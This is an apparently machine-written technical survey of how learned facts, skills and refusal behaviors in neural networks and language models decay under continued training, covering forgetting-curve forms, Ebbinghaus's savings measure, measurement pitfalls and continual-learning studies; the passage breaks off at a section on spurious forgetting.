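# How trained behaviors decay under continued training, and what plateaus reveal

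## Trained behaviors, continued training and forgetting curves

Forgetting occurs when a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on something else. Researchers usually track it by testing the network on the old material at intervals and plotting the score against the amount of new training. The score often falls steeply at first, then more slowly, and sometimes appears to level off. Forgetting matters to anyone who trains a model in stages, because a later stage can weaken or remove behaviors learned in an earlier one, such as refusing dangerous requests.

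In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught an open language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a set of invented facts, including "Myrorak's element is zoridium". The model then trained on a stream of about 3,000 other new facts, without reminders of the first set. A second copy of the model had nearly the same training, but its text mentioned Myrorak without ever connecting it to zoridium, which was connected to another name instead.

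After 100 steps of the stream, the first copy's preference for the right answer had fallen most of the way to the second copy's level. Zhou then trained both copies on the fact. The copy that had learned it before needed about 0.7 fewer updates, which is about 18% of the roughly four updates required for a new fact.

The effect is modest, and the forgetting was only partial. At the low point, the first copy still gave the right answer odds about one and a half times as high as the second copy did. Zhou adjusted for this head start, and the first copy still relearned faster. An ordinary test would therefore have shown the fact as mostly gone, even though having learned it still changed how the model responded to further training. A low score could mean that training has destroyed the fact, or that the fact no longer reaches the output. If a score levels off above zero, the height of that plateau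 may not indicate how much is left to recover.

### How training changes a network

A network turns an input into an output using its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training changes the weights through gradient updates. For each batch of examples, the training program measures the network's error, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the move, and a higher rate causes more interference with earlier learning, as O'Reilly and McClelland note. A plain gradient update does nothing to protect earlier learning. Because many behaviors share the same weights, an update that improves one can damage another.

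Developers usually train language models in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and the updates make highly rated responses more likely.

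Low-rank adapters (LoRA) make fine-tuning take fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training only a small set of added ones. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. If a behavior produced by the original weights disappears when an adapter is added, removing the adapter restores it completely, because those weights never changed.

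### Terms for a falling score

A trained behavior is a fact, skill, refusal habit or triggered response that a model has learned in training and that a test can score. Continued training means any later weight updates on data that does not rehearse the behavior. The decay curve plots the score against the amount of continued training.

A plateau is a stretch of the observed curve where the score changes little. The floor is the level the score would approach if training continued forever, so we have to infer it. A score that stays near 40% between steps 500 and 1,000 is on a plateau, but it may still fall to 2% by step 150,000.

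The level at which a curve flattens also has to be compared with guessing. Zhou's facts each had eight possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would pick the right one about 12.5% of the time. A plateau at that level would be above zero, but it would not be evidence that the model remembered any of the facts.

Suppression means that a behavior disappears from the output while the internal features that support it remain. Latent retention is broader and covers any information about a lost behavior that remains in the weights or in the activations (the values the units take as the network processes an input), whether or not that information is enough to produce the behavior. Recoverability is how fully someone can restore the behavior and how much effort it takes.

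High recoverability alone does not prove retention, because some behaviors are easy to teach to any model, including one that never had them. Showing retention therefore requires a matched control, such as Zhou's second copy, which has the same training history except that it never learned the behavior.

### Passive forgetting, opposed training and unlearning

Quite different kinds of training can produce similar decay curves. In passive forgetting, the score for the old behavior falls as a side effect of training on data that has no bearing on it, such as Zhou's stream of unrelated facts.

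Other training directly opposes the behavior by teaching the model a different response to the same input. For example, a model that has learned that Myrorak's element is zoridium might then be trained on sentences giving it as queltrium. The score can collapse because the new answer has become more likely than the old one, even if the old association is largely intact. The forgetting curve then reflects how fast the model learned the new answer at least as much as how fast it lost the old one.

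Zhou tried overwriting with wrong answers at a higher learning rate to erase the remaining difference between the two copies. The difference shrank from about 0.4 to about 0.09 in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of the right answer). But both copies' accuracy had fallen to chance, and their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen to about 1,900. Zhou rejected the method because the copies matched only because the model had stopped working. A decay curve for one behavior is hard to interpret without also measuring how well the model works overall.

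Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge, such as private data or instructions for making a weapon. A low score is weaker evidence of forgetting here than in the two cases above, because unlearning methods typically train for the low score itself. Reaching it shows that the optimization worked, but not that the knowledge has left the weights, since a method that only blocks the output can score just as low.

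### Ebbinghaus and the savings measure

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory by relearning in 1879 and 1880, long before neural networks. His book *Memory* (Ebbinghaus, 1885) describes 163 double tests, most of them on eight rows of 13 nonsense syllables. He learned each row until he could recite it twice without error, waited between about 20 minutes and 31 days, and then relearned it to the same standard. He measured how much he had retained by how much time he saved in relearning.

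In its simplest form:

savings = (cost of first learning − cost of relearning) / cost of first learning

Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, give the example of a list that takes 25 repetitions to learn and, a day later, 20 to relearn. The saving is 5 out of 25, or 20%. Someone who can recite nothing from the list may still show a saving, so the measure can detect memory that a recall test misses.

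Murre and Dros also repeated the experiment, with Dros as the only subject. The two sets of results, as percentages saved, run as follows.

| Interval | Ebbinghaus | Dros |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2 | 47.2 |
| 1 hour | 44.2 | 37.3 |
| 9 hours | 35.8 | 27.6 |
| 1 day | 33.7 | 31.7 |
| 2 days | 27.8 | 23.0 |
| 6 days | 25.4 | 16.8 |
| 31 days | 21.1 | 4.1 |

Ebbinghaus forgot more in the first hour than in the following month. The decline at the end was so slow that he expected the effect of the first learning to vanish only after an indefinitely long time. He was extrapolating from the slope, and Murre and Dros's replication suggests caution about this. The steep early part was much the same, but at 31 days Dros had saved only 4%, or about 14% after a correction for learning times that rose over the course of the study. Two subjects in an earlier German replication saved 26% and 20%.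 Murre and Dros could not determine the reason for the difference. One possibility is that Dros learned many more lists in the meantime, in which case savings at long delays would depend on what the subject did during the interval.

Savings also fails to measure forgetting when material takes a single exposure to learn. Relearning it will also take a single exposure, so the formula gives 100% however much the subject has forgotten. In its favor, *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure* argues that savings, unlike the probability of recall, does not depend on how strongly the subject initially learned the material. The argument assumes that memory strength grows in proportion to learning time, which gradient training does not guarantee.

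Carrying the measure over to networks takes two changes. The clock is different, for a start. Ebbinghaus counted hours and days, but a stored network that receives no updates forgets nothing, so the horizontal axis has to be some amount of training. The baseline changes as well. After a long stretch of continued training a model may have become quicker or slower at learning anything of that type, and its own first learning is then a poor yardstick. Savings in a network is therefore the relearning advantage over a matched control. If the control needs 40 updates to reach a set score and the model that once had the behavior needs 30, the saving is 10 out of 40, or 25%. (Zhou's 18% is a slight variant, which divides the advantage over the control by the cost of teaching a fact from a separate, never-seen set.)

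### Catastrophic interference

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported that neural networks could forget far more abruptly than people do, which they called catastrophic interference. They trained a small network on the 17 "ones" addition facts, such as 1+1 and 9+1, until it got all of them right, and then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth.

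In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They gradually forgot the first list as they learned the second. To compare networks with people, McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, in which the new training contradicted the old, and the forgetting was catastrophic. French attributes this to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalize to inputs it has not seen.

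Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the addition network and got the same collapse. On their 16 ones problems, the average number correct fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. But they disputed the original conclusion, attributing much of the collapse to a rigid schedule that drilled one block of problems and never returned to it. They also found that the network relearned the ones faster than it learned a comparable new set. According to French, later work showed that not all catastrophic forgetting is shallow enough to allow this faster relearning.

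Larger networks have not solved catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to keep learning without forgetting what they learned earlier.

### Three forms for a decay curve

Descriptions of decay curves mostly draw on three formulas. In each, s(t) is the score after an amount t of continued training. The first is the exponential:

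s(t) = a·e^(−λt)

Here a is the starting score and λ is the decay rate. Every equal stretch of training removes the same fraction of the remaining score, so the curve has a fixed half-life, ln 2/λ. *Retroactive Interference Model of Power-Law Forgetting* points out that, for a collection of memories, this means each memory has the same chance of disappearing in the next interval, whatever its age.

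The next formula adds exponentials together, with a constant floor:

s(t) = c + a₁·e^(−λ₁t) + a₂·e^(−λ₂t)

The constant c is the floor. One component decays quickly and the other slowly, and further terms are possible. Suppose c is zero, the fast component starts at 0.6 and decays at a rate of 1/100 per step, and the slow component starts at 0.4 and decays at 1/50,000 per step. By step 500 the fast component has almost gone and the score is 0.40. At step 1,000 it is 0.39. Anyone who stopped there would see a plateau at about 40%, but with continued training the score would fall toward zero, reaching 0.02 by step 150,000.

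The power law is the remaining form:

s(t) = a·(1 + t/τ)^(−β)

The constant τ sets the time scale and β the steepness. The fraction lost per step is β/(τ + t), which shrinks as t grows, so whatever has lasted a long time decays slowly. The curve never stops falling, and its limit is zero. In the power law that Murre and Dros fitted to Ebbinghaus's data, the exponent is about 0.13, so waiting ten times as long cuts the savings by about a quarter.

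A single exponential fits human data poorly. Murre and Dros found it much worse than the alternatives for all four subjects they compared. Choosing between the other two curves is harder. Wixted and Ebbesen (1991), in *On the Form of Forgetting*, found that a power law beat five rival curves in two experiments with people and one with pigeons. Rubin and Wenzel (1996), in *One hundred years of forgetting*, fitted 105 two-parameter formulas to 210 published data sets and could hardly separate the best four. Rubin, Hinton and Wenzel (1999), in *The Precise Time Course of Retention*, collected much more precise data and found that none of the 105 formulas fitted adequately, so they used a sum of exponentials instead.

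Murre and Dros also fitted a sum of two exponentials, with no floor, to Ebbinghaus's results. The fast part has a half-life of about 36 minutes and the slow part one of about 45 days. Averaged over the four subjects, the sum scored slightly better than the power law on a measure that penalizes extra parameters, but by less than the margin they treat as meaningful. On Ebbinghaus's own data, the power law did better. They also warn that adding exponentials will improve the fit to almost any curve, so a good fit is weak evidence that two separate processes exist. Both formulas can therefore fit the same measurements but give different values beyond the measured range, where a power law keeps falling toward zero and a sum of exponentials with a positive c levels off at c.

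## How the choice of metric, clock and checkpoints changes the curve

Before fitting any of these formulas, a researcher has to choose a score, a measure of the amount of training, and the points at which to test. Those choices can make the same training run look like a steady decline, a fast drop that levels off, or a cliff.

### One decline on three scales

Suppose a model is asked a factual question with two possible answers, and each step of continued training lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 0.01. Over 800 steps, the log-odds L fall from +4 to −4. The probability of the right answer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Under greedy decoding, the model always gives the more probable answer.

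| Step | Log-odds | Probability | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | 0.98 | right |
| 200 | +2 | 0.88 | right |
| 300 | +1 | 0.73 | right |
| 400 | 0 | 0.50 | tie |
| 500 | −1 | 0.27 | wrong |
| 600 | −2 | 0.12 | wrong |
| 800 | −4 | 0.02 | wrong |

The log-odds fall at a constant rate. The probability stays high at first, falls 46 percentage points between steps 300 and 500, and then falls only 10 over the last 200 steps. The greedy score switches from right to wrong at a single step. Anyone who started measuring the probability at step 400 would see a fast phase followed by a slow one.

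The step at which that cliff occurs depends on how likely the wrong answers are. With eight possible answers, and the seven wrong ones equally likely, the right answer would remain the most likely until its probability fell below 1/8, at about step 595. Averaging over many facts smooths the curve, because their cliffs come at different steps. Exact-match scores fall faster for longer answers, because every token (a word or word fragment) must be right. If each of four tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.66. At 0.7 per token, that drops to 0.24.

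No single scale is correct. Log-odds can make a trivial change look large. No user would notice a fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999, but it lowers the log-odds by 2.3. Zhou computed log-odds from the probability of the full answer relative to the eight valid answers for that question. This keeps a general change in the model's vocabulary or style from looking like forgetting.

A cliff is not always an artifact of the metric. Researchers have a similar dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow or train. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that exact-match accuracy can jump while the underlying likelihood improves smoothly, but that some sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics. Plotting a continuous score next to the pass-or-fail one shows which case applies.

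### Sampling and test format

At step 800 the fact in the example scores zero under greedy decoding. If the model instead sampled answers according to their probabilities, it would be right about 2% of the time and would have about a 69% chance of being right at least once in 64 attempts.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearned models by scoring the most revealing of k sampled responses. In almost all settings, the score rose sharply with k. One question was which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. Under greedy decoding, three unlearned models produced irrelevant text, but each gave the right answer, 669, in at least one of 64 samples. A comparison model retrained without the text to be forgotten also gave the right answer at least once in 64 samples. A best-of-64 score therefore needs a control, since any model has many chances to guess in 64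 attempts.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar gap. Unlearning appeared to have worked under greedy decoding, but the upper bound on expected leakage was above 10% for 38% of questions. Actual leakage may be lower.

Test format also matters. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on new tasks and tracked nine older abilities. Most of the loss appeared in tests where the model writes out a response, such as coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, while scores on tests with fixed answer options stayed comparatively stable. The two groups of tests also cover different abilities, so format may not fully explain the difference. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both formats, which would help separate lost knowledge from difficulty in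 producing it.

### Steps, tokens and parameter movement

Training steps are the usual horizontal axis, but steps vary in size. A step on 64 examples processes eight times as much text as a step on 8 examples of the same length. Counting tokens corrects for this, but it ignores the learning rate.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, use the movement of the weights as a clock:

Δₜ = ‖Θₜ − Θₜ₋₁‖₂

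τₜ = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ

Here Θₜ is the list of all trainable weights after step t, and Δₜ is the straight-line distance the weights move in that step. The total of these distances, τₜ, is the cumulative update norm. Feng and colleagues used it to decide when to retrain a model on old examples, and they defined one "day" as the total distance moved over the first 24 steps. Training reached day 7 between about steps 140 and 180, depending on the task. If every step had moved the weights equally, it would have reached day 7 at step 168, so the two clocks differed by less than a fifth. Scheduling the retraining by movement instead of by steps raised the average final score from 41.3 to 42.5 on one sequence of tasks.

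The cumulative norm measures the length of the path, which can be much greater than the distance from the starting point. After 100 equal steps, the weights are 100 step-lengths away if every step went in the same direction, but typically only about 10 away if the directions were random.

Neither the length of a task's "day" nor the distance the weights drift is a reliable measure of forgetting. Feng and colleagues found no significant correlation between the length of a task's "day" and how much of that task the model eventually forgot (r = 0.22, p = 0.45). Joshi and colleagues measured weight drift with several norms and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not.

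Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared possible predictors of forgetting. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, continued training on digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The change in the weights explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on the norm used to measure it. The KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the digit task, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ, explained 96%. In their language-model experiments, KL divergence explained 71%.

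That result may not hold everywhere. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL divergence and forgetting on one dataset, but often a negative one on another. Each comparison had only six data points.

Matching runs by their progress on the new task has the same weakness. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, two training setups ended about one point apart on a tool-use task, but the one with a lower learning rate and smaller batches kept about nine points more on the older abilities.

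### How a falling learning rate creates a false plateau

Developers often reduce the learning rate during a run. Suppose it falls in a straight line to zero over 1,000 steps, and forgetting is proportional to the learning rate. A score that starts at 90% and ends at 50% will reach 60% by step 500 and 50.4% by step 900. The last 100 steps will look flat because they contain only 1% of the run's learning rate, summed over all steps. Another 500 steps at the original rate would take the score down to 10%.

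Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, found a dependence of this kind in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on general web text and then trained them on a different collection. They compared the loss (prediction error) on the original text with what it would have been if training on that text had continued. The difference followed

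ΔL = B·(1 − (1 + E·S)^(−β))

where S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps of continued training, and B, E and β are fitted constants. At a constant learning rate, S grows in proportion to the number of steps and the curve still flattens, so some of the slowdown is real. When the rate falls toward zero, S itself stops growing, which flattens the curve further. Plotting against S removes that second effect.

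Wang and colleagues also found that lowering the learning rate by itself reduces the loss. An old ability can therefore seem to stabilize, or even recover, near the end of a run. Rounding may add to the problem. Shenfeld and colleagues found that in bfloat16, a common low-precision format, small updates could be rounded away, leaving some weights unchanged.

Even at a constant learning rate, however, some steps can cause more forgetting than others. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) shows that the learning rate times the square root of the batch's loss limits how much a model can forget in one step. This limit is typically highest early on, when the model is still bad at the new task. The actual forgetting in a step may be far below the limit.

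One way to test a suspected false plateau is to restore the original learning rate and keep training on the same data. If the score starts to fall again, it had not reached its floor. The matched control should get the same treatment, because a sudden rise in the learning rate can disturb any model.

### How often to test

A curve can also miss changes between checkpoints. With widely spaced checkpoints, Zhou's learned and control copies appeared to be closest at step 250, with a gap of about 1.1 to 1.5 nats (natural log-odds). More frequent testing put the low point at about steps 75 to 125, with a gap of only 0.38 to 0.43 nats. The wide spacing had made the learned copy's smallest advantage in odds look like a factor of 3 to 4.5 instead of 1.5. After the low point, the gap partly reopened, although the training stream never repeated the fact.

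De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, had already shown this kind of dip in image classifiers. Their network learned 20 groups of images in turn, with some stored examples of earlier groups mixed in. They averaged the lowest accuracy recorded for each earlier group. This average was 3.6% when they tested every 1,000 steps, 3.1% every 100 steps, 1.4% every 10 steps and 0.5% every step.

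Noise explains part of that trend, because the minimum of many noisy measurements tends to be lower than the minimum of a few. But the accuracy curves also drop sharply when the task changes and then partly recover, which noise alone would not produce. Extra checkpoints are most useful just after the data changes, because the curves tend to move fastest there.

### Chance, controls and seeds

To correct a multiple-choice score for guessing, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a, the share of answers it knows is

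(k·a − 1)/(k − 1)

On a four-option test, a plateau at 40% then means that the model knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest. Guessing also makes the model appear to forget individual answers. If this model guesses afresh on the next test, 15% of all questions will change from right to wrong, and another 15% from wrong to right, with no change in what it knows. Harmon and colleagues' correction for chance would remove only 12 of those 15 points, because it uses the overall error rate of 60% instead of the 75% error rate on guesses.

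A model may favor one option when unsure instead of guessing evenly, so a matched control is a better reference than theoretical chance. The control's score can also change during continued training. Suppose the model that learned the behavior stays at 40% while the control rises from 12% to 35%. Its curve is flat, but its advantage over the control has shrunk from 28 points to 5.

Differences between models should also be compared with the ordinary variation between training runs. Zhou planned to treat the learned and control copies as equivalent if the Jensen-Shannon distance between their answers, which is zero for identical probability distributions, fell below 0.03. In runs that left the model working, the copies never got closer than about 0.042. But models with the same history and different random seeds were at least 0.040 apart on average, so even identically taught models would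 have failed the test.

This shows that researchers need to measure seed variation before they choose a margin. The learned and control copies were not necessarily equivalent, since they still differed by about 0.4 nats at their closest. Different phrasings of a question also put a single model's answers 0.191 apart.

An average over seeds can also match none of the individual runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that when models were trained to add numbers with different seeds, their scores fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous metric. That experiment was about learning, but if forgetting works the same way, a plateau at 40% could be the average of equal numbers of runs at 75% and 5%.

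### Checking for general damage

A behavior can also disappear because the model has stopped working, as in Zhou's attempt to overwrite facts at a high learning rate. Milder damage is easier to miss. Harmon and colleagues found that models with extra pretraining on code could answer a simple factual question and then go on to write code, which made the answer hard to extract. An automatic scorer could mistakenly count the fact as forgotten.

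General damage to a model can raise or lower its safety score, depending on the metric. A model that answers a dangerous request with gibberish fails a test that measures refusals but passes one that counts harmful answers.

Running unrelated tests at the same checkpoints, along with perplexity on ordinary text, can help show whether a model has lost a specific behavior. If refusal falls together with mathematics and coding, the refusal curve alone is weak evidence that the model has lost a specific safety behavior. A few tests may be enough. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the nine older abilities they tested changed together across training settings. For all three new tasks, tests of general knowledge, mathematics and refusal led them to choose the same settings as the full set of tests did.

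### What a decay curve should report

To make a decay curve interpretable, researchers should report a continuous score as well as the success rate, along with the prompts and decoding method. They should mark every checkpoint and give the batch size, token count and learning-rate schedule, so that readers can replot the curve on another clock. They should plot chance performance, the matched control and each seed on the same axes, and show the unrelated tests alongside. For any plateau, they should state what share of the run's total learning rate fell within it, because 100 steps at a rate near zero barely test whether a behavior lasts.

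## How facts and skills fade in continual learning

In continual learning, a model trains on one task after another, and researchers test how well it still performs the earlier ones. A few studies have tested often enough to show how the speed of forgetting changes as training continues.

Feng and colleagues measured forgetting in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as it trained on ten consecutive tasks from the SuperNI benchmark. During training on each task, they recorded the model's loss on the tasks it had already learned.

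| Steps into the new task | Rise in old-task loss per step | Share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0–60 | 0.0023 | 39% |
| 60–120 | 0.0018 | 31% |
| 120–180 | 0.0010 | 17% |
| 180–240 | 0.0005 | 8% |
| 240–300 | 0.0003 | 5% |

The loss rose about seven times as fast in the first 60 steps as in the last 60. The model's updates got smaller during each task, which alone would slow forgetting. But the average update over the first 140 to 180 steps was within about 20% of its initial size, and by then the rate of forgetting had more than halved. Smaller updates probably explain only part of the slowdown.

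Feng and colleagues did not fit a curve to these rates, and the rates do not show that the loss had leveled off. At 0.0003 per step, another 1,000 steps would add 0.30 to the loss, almost as much as the 0.35 added in the first 300 steps.

Their experiments with replay, in which the model retrains on stored examples of old tasks, indirectly support the fast-then-slow pattern. With the same amount of replay, a schedule that began with frequent sessions and then spaced them out led to an average final score of 42.5, compared with 40.9 for evenly spaced sessions and 37.2 for a schedule that began with long gaps.

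### Curves fitted to forgetting

Other researchers have fitted equations to forgetting. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues followed individual facts. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open language model, from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about invented people, places and institutions into the ordinary data. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, and then never again. At every step, the researchers measured the log-probability of a key phrase from the passage. They defined the retained share of the gain as

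R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

where ℓ_before is the log-probability before the model first saw the passage, ℓ_peak is the highest value just after the last exposure, and ℓ(t) is the value t steps after that peak. R starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the whole gain has gone. Over roughly the next 1,000 steps, it fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of t:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a·log(t₂/t₁)

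Every doubling of the time since the last exposure therefore erased the same share of the original gain. The line explained more than 80% of the variation for exact wording and paraphrases, and more than 65% for questions that required combining several sentences.

Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but a power law gives a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. The difference affects long-run predictions, because their line reaches zero at a definite time, while a power law only approaches it. They used that time to argue that a model can learn a fact only if the fact recurs more often than some threshold. That argument relies on extending the line well beyond the steps they measured.

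The decay constant a also depended on how the model trained. At a checkpoint midway through pretraining, the constant for exact wording was 0.25 after the model had seen the same passage ten times and 0.21 after it had seen ten paraphrases. When the batch size was cut from 2,048 to 128 sequences, the model was projected to forget completely what it had learned after dozens of times fewer tokens. A late checkpoint seemed to forget repeated passages more slowly than earlier checkpoints did, but the difference disappeared when all the checkpoints trained at the same learning rate.

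A falling learning rate can hide forgetting if researchers test only the finished model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares OLMo 2 models that trained once on an extra copy of a document during pretraining with controls that trained on the same data afterwards. Over tens of billions of tokens, the earliest documents kept only 21% of their peak effect, while the latest kept 82% of theirs to the end of training. But the late documents had a smaller peak effect, because the learning rate was lower by then. The two differences happened to cancel out, so early and late documents were about equally detectable in the finished model.

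For fine-tuning, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 experiments on 12 kinds of text. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the pretraining data and fitted

ΔL = A·D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

where D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of model parameters, p is the share of pretraining data mixed into the fine-tuning data, and the remaining letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. For scientific papers, α was 0.74, β was 0.30 and B was 544. Apart from the small constant E, ten times as much fine-tuning data then doubles the forgetting, and a model ten times as large has less than a fifth of it. Mixing in 1% of pretraining data cuts it to about a quarter.

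Each point in that fit comes from a separate run, at the checkpoint that did best on the new data. The formula can therefore predict how much a model will have forgotten by that checkpoint, but not how forgetting progresses during the run.

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reports that a 2.7-billion-parameter model's memory of one batch of text seemed to approach a baseline above zero. This is an observed plateau, and memory might still fall below it with more training.

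| Study | What it tracked | Curve fitted | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Retained gain in log-probability | Straight line in log(steps) | About 1,000 steps after the last exposure |
| Wang and colleagues | Rise in loss on general web text | Power-law approach to a ceiling, in summed learning rate | Models up to 1.7 billion parameters |
| Bethune and colleagues | Rise in pretraining loss | Power law in tokens and model size | 0.3 to 30 million tokens; 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters |
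| Feng and colleagues | Rise in old-task loss | None | 300 steps per task |

The two fits of forgetting over time imply different endpoints. If Chang and colleagues' line holds, a fact's whole gain eventually disappears, while Wang and colleagues' curve implies that the damage to general prediction stops growing. Both could be right, since a model might lose individual facts completely while keeping most of its ability to predict ordinary text.

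### Single items behave differently from averages

A smooth average curve can also hide erratic changes in individual items. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned image classifiers on retinal scans and bird photographs and checked every training image after each pass through the data. Many images switched back and forth between right and wrong. Less than 1% declined steadily after the model learned them. For images the model forgot at least once, an exponential curve fit no better than a flat line, and adding a floor or switching to a power law did not help.

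These images stayed in the training data throughout, so the experiment does not show what happens when rehearsal stops. Daga and Ramu contrast it with a 2025 study by Kline, who removed one digit from the training data of a network that recognized handwritten digits. Kline reported that recall of the missing digit declined along a power law. But this was an average over all images of that digit, which can fall smoothly even if recall of each image flips abruptly.

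Networks also forget some items much more readily than others. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, trained ten networks on half the classes in an image collection and then on the other half. As soon as the second task began, the networks tended to misclassify the images they had learned slowly, but they still classified most of the quickly learned images correctly at the end. The correlation between learning speed and retention was 0.995. It comes from averages over groups of images, so it overstates how well learning speed predicts whether the networks will remember any single image.

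The early drop in an average score may come mostly from the loss of fragile items. The remaining items are more durable, so the average then falls more slowly, even if no single item follows a fast-then-slow curve.

### Twenty facts, one after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one at a time. A typical one was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a low-rank adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next, so every new fact changed weights that already held the earlier ones.

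The study compared two types of training data. Repeated-statement training showed the model the same sentence repeatedly in two fixed formats. Varied-example training used 24 different texts for each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, practical consequences and contrasts with common knowledge.

The test questions were new to the models. Some asked for the fact directly, and others required using it, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, an answer was correct only if it gave the exact conclusion the question asked for. Under lenient grading, an answer that stated the fact without resolving the question also counted. Right after learning one fact from repeated statements, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading, so they could often recite a fact they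 could not use. With varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. Training on repeated statements for 192 steps instead of 24 did not consistently improve the models' ability to use the fact.

After training on all twenty facts, the models that saw repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen under strict grading, while the models that saw varied examples answered 46%. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%, respectively.

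That comparison changes the training data for every fact at once, so varied examples might make a fact more durable or do less damage to facts learned earlier. To separate these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one original fact and then ten later ones, choosing the type of data independently for each stage. They repeated this for 24 original facts with three random seeds. The table shows strict accuracy on the original fact at the end of training.

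| Original fact learned from | Later facts from repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Switching the later facts to varied examples raised retention by an average of 37.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 28.9 to 46.3. Switching the original fact to varied examples changed retention by −2.4 points, with an interval that included zero. In this setting, how long a fact lasted depended almost entirely on what the model was trained on afterward. A decay curve from one stream of training data may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same fact would survive a different stream.

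It is less certain why varied examples help. Repeating one sentence for 24 steps moved the weights further than spending those steps on varied examples, and O'Neill and colleagues did not equalize the size of these changes, so the benefit could come from broader data, smaller updates or both. They did test whether successive adapters interfered because they changed overlapping parts of the weights. A penalty that pushed the adapters into more separate directions cut the overlap by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required using a fact was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to establish a benefit.

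O'Neill and colleagues also looked for traces of facts that the models could no longer produce. Across three runs of training on repeated statements, they found 54 cases, counting each run separately, in which a model failed every question about a fact it had learned. For each case, they measured how much learning the fact had raised the log-probability of a standard sentence stating it, relative to the original model, and how much of that gain remained. The median was 69%. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later, which suggests that newer facts were displacing older ones in the models' output.

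The 69% may overstate how much the models retained about each fact, because the baseline was the original model, which had trained on none of the invented facts. A matched control trained only on the other nineteen facts might also have assigned the sentence a higher probability than the baseline did, from training on similar sentences. O'Neill and colleagues did not test whether the lost facts could be recovered from the models' internal activations.

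The wrong answers may also reflect general damage to the models. After models were taught twenty facts through varied examples, their scores on unrelated mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. But when the researchers put the facts in the prompt, the same models correctly answered 77% of the questions that required using them, compared with about 46% otherwise. The models could still reason with the facts, so much of their loss was specific to retrieving them. This check does not cover the models trained on repeated statements, which accounted for nearly all the complete failures.

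### Spurious forgetting

A model can also fail questions because it no longer applies what it knows. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call this a loss of task alignment and call the resulting drop in performance spurious forgetting.

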